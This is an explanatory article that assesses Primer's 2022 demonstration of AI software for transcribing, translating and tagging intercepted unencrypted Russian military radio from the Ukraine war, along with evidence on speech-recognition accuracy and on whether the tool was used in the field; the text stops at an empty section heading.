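# Primer AI's analysis of intercepted Russian radio traffic in the Ukraine war

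## Who is Primer, and why could outsiders hear Russian military radio?

On 4 April 2022 the US software company Primer announced in a blog post, *A New Era of Warfare* (2022), that it had run recordings of Russian military radio from the war in Ukraine through its artificial-intelligence tools. The tools transcribed the speech, translated it into English and picked out orders, places and weapons. Wired published an article about the work the same day. The recordings were available to outsiders because some Russian units were talking on unencrypted radio, and receivers open to the public were carrying it live on the internet.

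### The company

Sean Gourley, a physicist from New Zealand, founded Primer in 2015 and was still its chief executive when the radio work came out. Hackett (2017) profiled him for Fortune in *AI Startup Raises Millions to Digest Intel for Spies, Financiers and Walmart*, when the company first sought publicity. Gourley had earned a doctorate at Oxford and co-founded Quid, a data-visualisation firm. His research on the mathematical structure of insurgencies in places such as Iraq and Afghanistan had made the cover of Nature in 2009.

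Primer's early software summarized large numbers of documents in a briefing. In the demonstration Hackett watched, it condensed a stream of Bitcoin headlines into one page with charts, maps and a timeline. Primer had raised $14.7 million from investors including In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence community. Its customers included Walmart, the Singaporean state fund GIC and some US spy agencies. Gourley said he did not know which agencies, because In-Q-Tel managed the relationship. The software already handled Russian text, as well as English and Chinese.

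In October 2020 Primer (2020) announced a multi-million-dollar award from the US Air Force and Special Operations Command, under a federal programme that pays small firms to develop technology. Most of the publicity went to a planned system for spotting disinformation. The award also covered a dashboard to follow "tactical events" and give commanders the main points in near real time, which was closer to what Primer would later try with radio. Defense One's *Can AI Detect Disinformation?* (2020) describes John Bohannon, the company's director of science, showing how the software sorted news and social media posts about the fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan by who was claiming what. The reporter judged that the software's output was roughly what a newspaper story would have provided. Primer had yet to achieve its aim of scoring claims for credibility. Nextgov's *Air Force Turns to Machine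 Learning to Fight COVID-19 Disinformation* (2020) reported a further Air Force contract, worth $1 million, covering falsehoods about the pandemic.

By June 2021 the company had grown considerably. Primer (2021) reported a $110 million funding round, a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir, and an arrangement with Microsoft that included Microsoft's cloud services for secret and top-secret government work. The company was selling Automate, which let customers train their own language-analysis models without writing code, and Analyze, a searchable store for very large document collections. It had also added Arabic to its supported languages. All of this involved reading and writing text, and neither announcement mentioned processing speech.

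In March 2022, a few weeks before the radio post, the Air Force added Primer's federal subsidiary to a contract for linking sensors and forces across the services. Primer announced this as an award "with $950M ceiling", which is accurate but easy to misread. GovConWire's *23 Vendors Added to $950M Air Force Joint All Domain C2 Support* (2022) reports that 23 firms joined the contract that month, that 29 others had joined the previous summer, and that each received the right to compete for orders. The U.S. Army's *Army awards nearly $6 million for AI/ML technologies* gives a later and more typical sum, and lists Primer as one of 39 small businesses receiving up to $150,000 each. So when Primer published its radio demonstration, it was a well-funded company that had government customers but was still competing for orders.

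Gourley stepped down a year later. Primer's *Introducing our New CEO* (2023) named Sean Moriarty, formerly the head of Ticketmaster, as his successor, and Primer (2023) announced another $69 million two months after that. When The Washington Times (2024) visited the company's stand at a Pentagon conference, Primer had more than 130 employees. Its officials were telling people that its platform was used by analysts at the National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) for the United States. The agency declined to comment. Primer was also still working on speech. The same article reports that it was developing audio-to-text technology for planes with an intelligence partner it would not name.

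The company's leadership page still lists Moriarty as chief executive, along with a federal advisory board of eight former senior officers or intelligence officials. One ran the Defense Intelligence Agency and another ran US Africa Command. In August 2026 Primer's *Our products* listed three products. Delta analyses a customer's own documents together with public ones and links each statement to its source. Command monitors news and social media. Demarest (2023), in *How an AI company parsed misinformation early in Israel-Hamas war*, watched Command build a constantly updated timeline of that war from public posts. The third product is an interface for building Primer's functions into other software. By late November the home page, *From data to decision*, showed only Delta and the interface. Neither page advertises radio monitoring, though the home page lists transcripts among the material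 Primer's software can take in.

### Why the radios were open

Russia had secure radios, and some of its soldiers carried them into Ukraine. *Russian Comms in Ukraine*, by Sam Cranny-Evans and Thomas Withington of the London defence think tank RUSI (4 March 2022), describes two families of them. The Azart, which reached its first unit in 2017, is a digital set with built-in encryption and a range of about 18 kilometres. The older Akveduk family includes vehicle-mounted sets that can reach 350 kilometres. Near Kyiv, Ukrainian forces captured a Russian paratrooper who was carrying modern radios of both kinds. For years the Russian defence ministry had given the impression that most of the army had equipment like this.

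Cranny-Evans and Withington doubted it. In 2021 Russian investigators were looking into senior officers and the Azart's manufacturer for fraud and embezzlement, and defendants claimed that at least some of the sets came from China and had Russian elements added later. Users on Russian forums complained of short battery life. Another photograph in circulation showed a BaoFeng UV-82HP, a cheap Chinese civilian handset without military-grade encryption, which Ukrainian troops had supposedly taken from Russian soldiers. The two analysts could not confirm the photograph's origin.

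Distance made the radio problems worse as Russian columns drove deep into Ukraine. A captured soldier, quoted second-hand by RUSI, complained that officers had stationed themselves too far from the fighting for anyone to reach them by radio. According to The National's *Russia's unsecured radio chatter reveals military secrets in Ukraine* (2022), a Pentagon official believed that Russian forces had not prepared for such long, intense operations and were falling back on open channels because their secure ones were weak.

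The Russian army favors high-frequency (HF) radio for long distances, partly because it is hard to jam. HF transmissions can be encrypted, but much of what listeners found was unencrypted speech. RUSI considers three possible reasons. The users may not have cared who was listening, they may have been planting false information, or they may have been unable to encrypt because the devices had not arrived or did not work well. Deception is the weakest explanation, since reports from Ukraine suggested that the intercepted transmissions matched what Russian units then did.

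Outside experts told the Washington Post that Russian troops used open radios because of poor planning for a long-distance fight, uneven discipline (the open sets were simpler to use), and Russia's own attacks on Ukrainian networks that its troops had been relying on (Horton, 2022, *Russian troops' tendency to talk on unsecured lines is proving costly*, in a passage reprinted by Hot Air, 2022). The last explanation fits poorly with NPR's *How does Ukraine keep intercepting Russian military communications?*, which found Ukraine's phone and internet systems working in most places and reported speculation that Moscow had spared them for its own use. Ukraine also cut Russian numbers off from its phone network. Russian soldiers then seized phones from civilians, who reported the thefts, and this gave Ukrainian intelligence a list of numbers to listen to.

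A shortage of working secure radios, made worse by distance, explains the most. It accounts for a paratrooper having an Azart in the same week that other units were using open HF. It also fits the intercepts that Bandouil and Hall (2022) described in *‘Cover the town with artillery fire’*, in which one artillery unit could not reach its superiors and was swapping phone numbers with its neighbours. Troops who simply neglected encryption would not have had that problem. The evidence for this judgement is thin, however. Cranny-Evans and Withington were writing from outside the country a week into the invasion, and none of these explanations is based on a count of which units had which radios. The military analysts NPR consulted in April still found the lapse inexplicable.

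It is also unclear how much of the traffic was open. The experts in Bandouil and Hall's article thought that the vast majority of Russian communication was probably still going through secure channels. *New York Times Story on Intercepted Russian Forces Radio Communications*, from a hobbyist site that follows software radio, says that much of the invading force seemed to be using plain analogue voice. People who listen to open radio cannot easily settle this, because they cannot hear the secure traffic. The intercepts therefore come disproportionately from the units with the worst equipment or the worst radio habits, and an army judged by those units will look more disorganised than it is.

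### From a transmitter to a stranger's computer

A military radio transmits a soldier's voice on a radio wave. If the radio uses encryption, it first scrambles the speech with a key that only the intended receivers have. Without encryption, anyone in range with a suitable receiver can listen.

How far away a listener can be depends on the frequency. Handsets like the BaoFeng work at very high and ultra-high frequencies, which travel in roughly straight lines, so an eavesdropper has to be fairly near. High-frequency (HF) waves bounce off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and come down beyond the horizon. This let a Russian headquarters talk to a distant column, but it also let a hobbyist in another country hear both of them.

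The passing radio wave creates a tiny, rapidly changing voltage in the listener's antenna. A traditional receiver tunes and decodes this signal with dedicated circuits. A software-defined radio, or SDR, measures the voltage many times a second and sends the measurements to a computer, where software selects a frequency, filters out its neighbours and recovers the sound. (The Azart is also an SDR, with encryption added.) Some owners connect their SDRs to the internet, so that visitors can open a web page, choose a frequency and hear what the antenna is receiving live. Several people can listen to different frequencies on one receiver at once. WebSDR and KiwiSDR are the two systems mentioned most often in accounts of the war. Listeners can record a transmission by saving the sound to a file, and Primer's audio was recorded from internet-connected receivers in this way.

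A month before Primer's post, Hackaday's *The Battlefield That's 5 kHz Wide* (2022) explained how to listen to Russian military radio. Its example was "the Buzzer", a military station at 4625 kilohertz that for years had transmitted little but a monotonous buzz. Anyone in range with an HF receiver could tune in, and everyone else could use a WebSDR, preferably after dark if the WebSDR was in Western Europe. Listeners would also have heard music and other junk, because people had started transmitting over the Buzzer to disrupt it. People also disrupted Russian troops' radio conversations in Ukraine. FlowingData's *Intercepted Russian radio communications* (2022) points out that anyone with a ham radio could break into these conversations as well as record them, and that on several occasions someone drowned the soldiers out with the Ukrainian national anthem.

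Transmissions on an open channel are therefore hard to attribute. Each comes with a time and a frequency but no name, unit or map position, and the speaker may be a prankster.

### Who was already listening

Volunteers had been dealing with that problem by hand since the first days of the invasion. *For all targets*, by actualcontrol, follows one who picked up a Russian artillery unit's orders on 3 March, wrote them out and posted them. Bandouil and Hall, in The Independent, described a community of volunteers who called their effort Operation Russian Radio, and a private British intelligence company, ShadowBreak International, that worked with radio amateurs and translators around the world. In one recording a soldier gives instructions to shell a town. In another a voice asks for the dead and wounded to be taken to a collection point, and the replies seem to give numbers, 22 from one unit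 and five from another. The Independent could not verify the recordings, though they were consistent with video of Russian bombardment.

Newspapers used the material within weeks. The New York Times' *Russia Struggled to Capture a Ukrainian Town. Intercepted Radio Messages Show Why* (2022) drew on dozens of transmissions from the fighting for Makariv, outside Kyiv, and reported that the Russian army had supply problems and failing communications. Its journalists checked the transmissions against reports and videos of tanks in the places mentioned. The Financial Times made a film about the volunteers, and *Financial Times Story about Ukraine Radio Monitoring with WebSDRs* describes them translating recordings, testing whether they were genuine and collecting evidence of possible war crimes. An analyst in RUSI's *War in Ukraine* says the test is whether the traffic agrees with what is visible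 on the ground and with what other sources report.

Primer was not the first to find the open channels or hear the disarray on them. The volunteers had too few people to translate the recordings. Kirill Timchenko, an 18-year-old Ukrainian living abroad, told Bandouil and Hall that he had produced about 300 translations in four days with hardly any rest. That is about 75 a day from a fluent speaker, and ShadowBreak alone had hours of recordings.

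Software can take over parts of this work. Speech recognition turns Russian audio into a Russian transcript, and machine translation turns that transcript into another language. Named entity recognition marks the people, places and organisations in a text. Given the invented sentence "Petrov has left Makariv", it should label Petrov as a person and Makariv as a place, so that an analyst can call up every message about Makariv without reading the rest. When the programs run in sequence, each one works on the output of the one before. If static causes the speech recogniser to write another word instead of Makariv, the translator will translate that word, and an analyst who searches for the town will not find the message.

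## What did Primer build, and what did its demonstration show?

Primer built a chain of programs that took in sound from public web receivers and produced short English notes on what Russian soldiers were saying. According to Wired quotations on Primer's press page *As Russia Plots Its Next Move, an AI Listens to the Chatter*, which shares the Wired article's title, the company already sold software that transcribed and translated phone calls and pulled out key terms. Gourley told Wired that his engineers had adapted it to collect audio from web feeds, remove noise, handle Russian speech and highlight statements that mattered on the battlefield. His post of 4 April describes the steps in more detail.

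### From static to English text

The audio came from websdr.org. One program downloaded it as WAV files, and another reduced the static. Primer then discarded clips that contained music or people speaking other languages, since these were unlikely to be military traffic.

Anyone working with these channels would have needed such a filter. Business Insider's *Ukrainians mocked Russian troops while jamming their unsecured radio networks* (2022) describes an exchange that The New York Times found in recordings from Makariv. A soldier with the call sign Buran-30 asked someone to respond more clearly, and a jammer answered with a whistled tune. At another point a voice told him to go home. If the tune and the soldier's request were in the same cut, a filter that drops whole cuts would lose both. It would not remove a heckler who spoke Russian. Primer did not report how much it discarded, or whether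 anyone listened to the discarded cuts.

The software then transcribed the remaining audio and translated it into English. It also separated the speakers (diarization) so that a conversation could be read as an exchange between two people. Human experts could then review the output and see where the models had performed poorly. Primer did not make clear whether these experts corrected the transcripts before the analysis began, in which case the results would be partly due to their work.

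Primer ran five analytical tools on the prepared text.

| Tool | What it does | What Primer reported about it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic model | Labels a recording with its main subjects | In the published example, the labels were user names |
| Dialogue summariser | Condenses a conversation into a short overview | Speakers who kept saying their own names caused trouble |
| Call-to-action model | Finds orders and marks when someone gave them | Primer hid the date in its example |
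| Weapons classifier | Finds mentions of military equipment | It missed "Helis" |
| Named entity recognition | Marks people, places and organisations, and works out which mentions belong together | It needed retraining to pick up map coordinates |

Primer emphasized the call-to-action model most. Analysts could subscribe to a live feed of its output in Primer's Command product or on the shared digital map that a headquarters uses to follow a battle. They would not need to know Russian or spend hours listening to several frequencies.

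### One afternoon's work

Primer said that "one afternoon's work" on the recordings had shown Russian forces reporting heavy fire, losing tanks and receiving orders to retreat. In one published example, two soldiers were lost and confused. The company concluded that the Russian army was disorganised and bogged down.

None of this is surprising, and much of it agrees with what volunteers and journalists had already found by listening. Primer's distinctive claim, made in its post, was that small teams could process hours or even days of intercepts in minutes. But Primer did not publish how many hours of audio it had processed, which matters because finding a retreat order in a thousand hours of recordings is a greater achievement than finding one in ten. It is also unclear whether the afternoon included building the system or only running it.

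Primer published no error rate for any of the programs and no comparison with human linguists. Such a comparison would have been fairly simple to arrange. A Russian-speaking analyst could have worked through the same recordings, and Primer could then have compared what each side found, what each missed and how long each took. The press page quotes Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, who told Wired that Primer had distinguished itself by its ability to parse language. Harding is an informed outsider with a favourable opinion, but she was not reporting a test.

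There was no published check against events either. Business Insider reports that when The New York Times used similar recordings, it compared them with video, photographs and statements from Ukrainian officials. Primer gave no unit, place or date for the retreat it described, so outsiders cannot check whether it happened. The company said it hid the date in one example to avoid revealing exact movements. That is a reasonable precaution in wartime, but it leaves readers with only a handful of examples that the company chose.

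Gregory Allen, who ran an AI governance project at CSIS, was more measured in CSIS's *Across Drones, AI, and Space, Commercial Tech Is Flexing Military Muscle* (2022), calling the work a noteworthy technical demonstration. He thought an expert military linguist would do better on a single channel, but that software could cover so many channels at once that matching it would take thousands of analysts. Allen offered no measurements for this comparison, but his argument about scale is reasonable, because Ukraine's volunteers had more recordings than they could translate, and a poor transcript of a recording that nobody would otherwise hear may still be useful.

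The software's usefulness depends on whether the analyst knows Russian. An analyst who does can use the transcripts to choose which recordings to play. A false alarm then wastes a few minutes of her time, although she may never hear a message that the software missed. Primer also hoped to serve analysts who don't know Russian, but they could not check a transcript against the recording. If a mistranslation produced an order that was never given, the order could appear on a commander's map and look like any other. The demonstration makes a reasonable case for using the software to sort recordings, but very little case for letting people who cannot understand the recordings rely on its output.

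### The failures Primer admitted

In Gourley's post, Primer wrote that its models were "not perfect" and described three problems, all of which came from the way soldiers talk on the radio.

The dialogue summariser had trouble with speakers who repeatedly said their own names. These were presumably call signs, which soldiers repeat so that listeners know who is talking. A name repeated in ordinary conversation is probably an important subject, but a repeated call sign may tell a reader almost nothing about what the message means. The same habit may explain why the topic model reduced one conversation to a list of user names, a result Primer presented as an example of the tool working.

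Primer had trained the weapons classifier the year before, during a crisis in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. Many more kinds of equipment had since arrived, and soldiers used informal words for them. The classifier did not connect "Helis" with helicopters. A Russian speaker would hardly notice the difference, but an analyst who searched the results for helicopters would miss the message.

The geolocation software, which works out where a message refers to, had never been trained on tactical radio and did not pick up map coordinates. This is probably the most serious of the three failures. Primer noted that coordinates are common in artillery units' radio traffic. They can reveal where shells are about to land, and a tool that picks out "Makariv" but not the grid reference misses the more precise information.

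### Did Primer retrain its models?

Primer addresses all three problems by retraining the software. A human analyst corrects a bad summary, or labels "Helis" as a kind of helicopter, and the software trains further on the corrected examples. Primer uses LightTag for this. It had been a LightTag customer for years before buying the business, according to Primer's *say goodbye to annotation lead times*.

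Accounts differ on how much retraining had already happened. According to the Wired passage that Primer quotes, adapting the tools had "in some cases" involved retraining models to recognise colloquial terms for military vehicles or weapons. Allen went further, writing that Primer's voice recognition would not have been nearly as valuable if the company had not "successfully retrained" it with new data from the conflict. Gourley's post mostly treats retraining as something customers can do. The summariser "can be retrained", and users can label new data to improve the initial weapons model. Will Knight, who wrote the Wired article, also spoke of retraining as a future step in WNYC's radio segment *The Role of AI in the Russia-Ukraine War*, saying "the idea would be" that the military would update the algorithms on the fly.

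Some of these accounts can be reconciled, since Primer's engineers may have retrained a few models before publication and left the rest for customers. The weapons classifier is harder to explain. Wired reported that Primer taught its models slang for military vehicles, but according to the post, the classifier failed on that kind of word. Primer calls it the "initial" classifier, so it may have been describing a version that it later improved.

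Allen's version has the least support. Wired's passage concerns software that highlights important statements, and such software could work entirely on text. Allen was writing about voice recognition, which turns sound into text. The post does not mention retraining the speech recogniser, and Allen did not explain how he knew about it. Nobody published results from before and after any retraining, so there is no public evidence that it succeeded. Most likely, Primer did some limited retraining on military vocabulary and was selling customers the means to do more.

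### How small errors add up

Losses multiply from one program to the next. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a message has to go through noise reduction, speech recognition, translation and named entity recognition, and that each step preserves 90% of the details that reach it. The share that survives is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656,

or about 66%. A third of the details disappear even though every program looks fairly good by itself. If speech recognition preserved only half the details and the other steps stayed at 90%, about 36% would survive.

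These are not estimates of Primer's performance. Real losses are also uneven, since a clear transmission may come through whole while a faint one loses nearly everything. The calculation leaves out false details, such as a town that nobody mentioned.

*VākQA* (2026) measured the effect in systems that answer spoken questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. When software transcribed the questions, it got about 30% of words wrong. As a result, 11.9% of the questions received worse answers than they did with perfect transcripts, and 4.8% received better ones. In one case the software replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding word, and the system answered "heat" instead of "fungus". Most questions did not receive worse answers, because many wrong words do not change what somebody is asking. Translation did more harm, lowering the average answer score from 3.63 to 2.74 even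 when the transcripts were perfect. When software did both the transcription and the translation, the score was between 2.44 and 2.80. Primer's translator may well have done better, because Russian and English have far more training text than Telugu.

A better language model does not necessarily make up for errors in a transcript. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) gave transcripts with errors to several language models of different ability. The errors reduced the models' performance by a similar proportion, which suggests that the transcripts had lost information that even the stronger models could not recover. In noisy conditions, a model that processed audio directly did better than a system that transcribed the speech first and then used a roughly comparable language model, presumably because it did not depend on a faulty transcript.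 Primer's 2022 system relied on transcripts, so the quality of its speech recognition limited every later step.

### How well does software transcribe noisy radio?

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number actually spoken. For example, if the software transcribes the invented message "three tanks hit near Makariv" as "free tanks hit near", it has one wrong word and one missing word out of five, an error rate of 40%. "Well three tanks were hit near Makariv" has two extra words and also scores 40%, but it keeps all the intelligence. The average error rate is therefore only a limited guide to whether a transcript is useful.

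There seems to be no published error rate for Russian battlefield radio. The closest test in Russian is *Pisets* (2026), which ran speech recognition on seven scientific lectures mixed with speech-like noise and music almost as loud as the lecturer. A variant of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser did slightly worse than the original in quiet but outperformed it as the noise increased. A company choosing a recogniser from tests on clean recordings could therefore pick the wrong one for radio. The lectures still differ from battlefield radio because lecturers speak in full sentences and do not use artillery slang.

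Police radio is a closer match in other ways, with its short messages, background noise, call signs and jargon. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested three freely available models on recordings from Baltimore. The average word error rates were 48% for Whisper-large-v2, 60% for the newer Whisper-large-v3 and 67.5% for a model from the Qwen family. These averages weight all messages equally, so short ones can push them up, since one mistake in a two-word message counts as 50%. The pattern of errors is more worrying, because Whisper consistently missed numbers in police codes and "adam", which officers say for the letter A. These are the equivalents of the call signs and grid references that a military analyst would want. Whisper showed similar biases even after further training on police speech.

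Retraining can still help a lot. Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) collected about 46 hours of transcribed Chicago police radio for *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*. The unmodified models tested on the final set of recordings had error rates between 47.5% and 51%, while another model reached 27% after training on 33 hours of the Chicago radio. If Primer did retrain its speech recogniser, as Allen believed, its accuracy could have improved a lot, but people would first have had to transcribe many Russian transmissions, and the invasion was less than six weeks old when the post appeared.

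Human transcribers also found the Chicago recordings difficult. Two people's transcripts of the same audio typically differed by 26% to 29% on the same measure, and about 13% of messages contained something a transcriber marked as unintelligible. Srivastava and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly with the software's, because the people heard long stretches of conversation while the software processed one message at a time. Even so, any assessment of Primer's system should allow for the errors human linguists make.

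In another experiment, Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, played spoken licence-plate numbers over a simulated emergency-service radio to 29 people and to several set-ups using Whisper or Google's speech recogniser. The people were more accurate than every set-up, especially when long bursts of errors damaged the signal. This fits Allen's view that a good linguist would beat a machine on a single channel, although the simulated radios were digital, and their faults sound different from static on an open analogue channel.

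Speech recognition usually has lower error rates on air traffic control than on police radio, but the averages can also mislead. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) examined a system with an average error rate of 26.8% on live traffic. Nearly a quarter of its transcripts had an error rate of at least 40%, and 9% were above 60%. An analyst reading similar transcripts of military radio would need some warning about which ones were unreliable.

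Some of these problems shrink when software has information about what a recording is likely to contain. Aviation researchers can give it a list of nearby aircraft, because planes broadcast their identities electronically. In *ATCCaps*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used such lists to build a collection of more than 170,000 recordings with 922 different call signs, and they argue that call signs need testing separately from ordinary words. In *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace*, Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose models handled pilots' radio calls poorly at first, but could identify aircraft accurately once given local terms, runway numbers, 50 labelled examples and a current list of planes in the area. Primer could have supplied Ukrainian place names and Russian military slang in a similar way, but a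 current list of Russian units and their call signs would have been much harder to get.

Primer's noise reduction may have made its transcripts better or worse. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, added noise to 500 mock medical consultations and ran them through four modern speech recognisers, with and without a widely used noise-reduction model. Cleaning the audio made the transcripts worse in all 40 combinations of recogniser and sound condition. With loud background noise, cleaning raised Whisper's error rate from 9% to 26%. This is probably because modern recognisers were trained on huge amounts of noisy audio, and cleaning removes parts of the speech that they use.

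Older recognisers, trained mainly on clean speech, often benefited from noise reduction. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) cites a method that cut errors by more than 30% on a standard test of noisy speech. OpenAI released Whisper several months after Primer's demonstration, and Primer did not disclose which kind of recogniser it had used. Primer could have found out whether noise reduction helped by transcribing a few dozen intercepts with and without it and checking the results by hand.

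A small set of human transcripts can also correct totals from a larger set of unreliable software transcripts. Suppose software finds the word "fuel" 3 times per 100 intercepts in a large collection. In a smaller sample, it finds the word 2.8 times per 100, but human listeners find it 5 times. The software missed 2.2 mentions per 100 in the sample, so an analyst adds 2.2 to 3 and estimates 5.2 per 100 for the whole collection. Molloy and colleagues tested this method on the Baltimore recordings, using human transcripts for a fifth of them. It gave reliable error margins for 56% of police keywords, compared with 43% for the software alone and 27% for the human sample alone.

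## Was the tool used in the war, and how are intercepts processed now?

There is good evidence that Primer ran its software on real Russian radio traffic, but no public evidence that Ukrainian forces acted on the results. It is also plausible that a customer, in Ukraine or elsewhere, had access to the software during the fighting, but nobody seems to have documented it.

### What Primer said about users

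There is little reason to doubt the recordings. Volunteers and newspapers were collecting similar traffic from public receivers, so Primer had no need to invent any. A company faking a demonstration would also hardly have chosen one in which its software failed to recognise a helicopter. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2022), Gourley remarked that soldiers "do talk a lot about coffee", which sounds like something he learned from the recordings. (He also mentioned baseball, an unlikely topic for Russian soldiers, so he may have been speaking loosely.)

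The evidence that anyone else had access is much weaker. Primer wrote in its April post that analysts "can subscribe" to the feed of orders, but it named no subscriber. It said it had built a system to monitor Russian radio continually, so the work had gone beyond a single batch of files. But it described the project as an opportunity to test its platform and ended the post by inviting readers to ask for a product demonstration. Knight told WNYC the same month that Primer was trying to market the technology to intelligence agencies.

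Primer had customers who might have tried the tool. Gourley told Physics Today that about 70% of its clients worked in defence and intelligence. But the American agencies among them had the least need for a feed from public receivers. Allen pointed out on WNYC that the National Security Agency could already intercept and translate military communications, using thousands of trained analysts and translators. Ukraine was a more obvious candidate, since in Allen's view AI made a "less perfect version" of this capability available to those who could not otherwise have it.

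Allen called the work a technical demonstration in a 2022 commentary for CSIS. According to the commentary, Primer had been unwilling to say directly whether the Ukrainian military was using its system, and the Ukrainian military was refusing to answer questions about its use of other commercial AI. The host of the WNYC programme said Wired's article left unclear whether Ukrainian troops had intercepted the conversation it described.

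Three months later, Gourley (2022), in *AI in Warfare*, told a US Chamber of Commerce commission that AI was already affecting the battlefield in Ukraine. One of his examples was AI that monitored radio and compared it with social media videos to track Russian troops in real time. He did not say whose AI this was or who was using it. A Ukrainian unit using Primer's software would have been an excellent example for his argument that the United States should buy military AI faster. But a confidentiality agreement could explain why he didn't mention one, so the omission is only weak evidence that no Ukrainian unit used the software.

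Gourley also told the commission that good algorithms are of no real use to soldiers until someone builds them into applications for essential tasks. The April demonstration does not meet this sensible standard, because Primer has not publicly shown that any soldier received the output.

Wartime secrecy could explain only part of the lack of evidence. Ukraine has never hidden that it listens to Russian troops, and in spring 2026 Kyiv Post was still reporting on intercepted calls that Ukrainian military intelligence had published. Ukraine has also become fairly open about some foreign suppliers. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) lists the defence ministry among several Ukrainian ministries that use Palantir's software. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022, and the company has a small team there adapting its software to front-line needs. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence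 minister, publicly praised the partnership after meeting Karp in May 2026.

There seems to be no comparable acknowledgement of Primer's radio software, and no denial either. The lack of acknowledgement makes a large and lasting role unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a short trial or a single unit having obtained access informally.

OC Media reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency said it had used recordings of Russian commanders' conversations to plan strikes on units of Akhmat, a Chechen force fighting for Russia, in the Sumy region. The agency claimed that 41 Akhmat fighters were killed and 87 wounded there between February and April, and that about a hundred more were missing. These are one side's figures, and the recordings came from a wiretap, with no mention of AI. But the agency named the source, target, place and result, so others can look for evidence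 against its claim. Primer has never made a claim of this kind about its software.

### How "deployed" came to sound like "used by Ukraine"

Some later accounts give a stronger impression that the tool was used in the war. In *Roles and Implications of AI in the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict*, Bendett (2023), a specialist in Russian military technology, wrote that Primer "has deployed its AI to analyze unencrypted Russian radio communications". This is accurate if "deployed" means put to work on real data, as it does among software engineers. Primer used the word this way at the start of its own post, where it said that it had been able to "deploy our AI tools" on the radio traffic.

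Military readers are likely to understand the word differently, since for an army, deploying something means sending it into the field. The sentence also appears under the heading "How the Ukrainian Military Uses AI", just after a passage on Ukraine's use of facial recognition from the US company Clearview AI, so a reader could easily conclude that Ukraine was using Primer's software too. Bendett did not say that or name any user, and his article adds no evidence to what Primer had announced fifteen months earlier.

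A second account, Wagstaff's (2023) *New Model Army* in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, credits Ukraine with developing AI that recognised and translated unencrypted Russian speech and extracted useful intelligence from it. This closely resembles Primer's demonstration and could be a garbled version of it. It could equally be an accurate description of Ukrainian software, because Ukraine had announced its own AI intelligence system that year. Either way, it is not evidence that Ukraine used Primer's product.

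### Five Chinese tea bags

The fullest public description of front-line listening is *Detecting Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’*, an Associated Press report published by The Star. AP journalists visited the Bunnies of Cherkess, a 50-man Ukrainian intelligence unit, in early 2024. Its members worked in shifts around the clock, listening through headphones in a basement about 12 kilometres from the part of the Serebryansky Forest they were helping to protect.

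The unit had much better access to the signals than Primer did. Its antennas were hidden in trees close to the Russian positions. It also had a direction-finding antenna, which locates a transmitter by triangulation. Listeners find the direction of a signal from two places and draw a line on a map from each, and the transmitter should be near the point where the lines cross. Primer's recordings came from public receivers and didn't include the transmitter's position.

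The unit heard the order, "Brew five Chinese tea bags on 38 orange." A soldier known as Mikhass understood that the Russians were about to fire five Chinese-made artillery shells at a particular Ukrainian position. He warned the commander there, who had a few minutes to get his men into their trenches. In the same code, cucumbers were mortars and carrots were grenade launchers. A number and a colour gave the location.

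Even if Primer's 2022 software had transcribed and translated every word of this order correctly, its weapons classifier would probably have found no weapon. Named entity recognition might have marked "Chinese", but it would have had no basis for labelling "38 orange" as a place. The call-to-action model might well have flagged the sentence, but only as an order to make tea. Gourley's pitch to Physics Today was that analysts could skip the soldiers' chatter about coffee and go straight to weapons and calls to action. Software trained to filter out talk about hot drinks could have discarded a warning of artillery fire.

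The transcript is already perfect but doesn't show what the words stand for, so better speech recognition would not solve this. The Star reports that the unit needed months to work out the meanings. Russian artillery fire helped because, as Mikhass explained, the Russians said where they would shoot and his unit then checked where the shells landed.

Suppose the listeners hear an order on Monday to fire on 38 orange, and shells hit a trench and a crossroads. On Wednesday they hear the same location again, and shells hit the trench and a farm. The trench is the only place hit both times, so it is probably 38 orange. The unit had decoded hundreds of points on its map, and many must have taken several rounds of shelling to identify confidently. If the Russians changed the code, the unit would have to redo much of this work.

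The same check can expose deception. The Russians knew that Ukrainians were listening and routinely broadcast false information. If an order to fire is false, no shells land at the location given in code. The listeners find this out only afterwards, but Mikhass has to decide at once whether to send a warning. A false warning sends soldiers into their trenches for nothing, which is usually acceptable. Moving troops to meet an attack that never comes could do much more harm. So the unit also compared what it heard with drone images and detailed maps of Russian positions.

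Software could still have helped these men a good deal. Once they knew "tea bags" meant shells, they could have labelled examples and retrained a model to flag every mention, as Primer recommended. Time-stamped transcripts would also have made it easier to match orders with explosions. Numbers would need special care, though, because a warning could go to the wrong trench if 38 was transcribed as 48. Whisper often missed numbers on Baltimore's police radio.

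The Star mentions that the unit had help from "specialised computer software" but does not specify whether this was a transcription system, a mapping program or something else. The report does show that, two years into the war, at least one Ukrainian unit still relied on people in headphones to understand Russian orders. The unit's commander, known as Cherkess, said soldiers needed to know whether an attack was coming that night, who would take part and whether they would have tanks. His men answered such questions by following troop rotations and equipment deliveries over time, which takes more than picking out a single order.

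### Griselda

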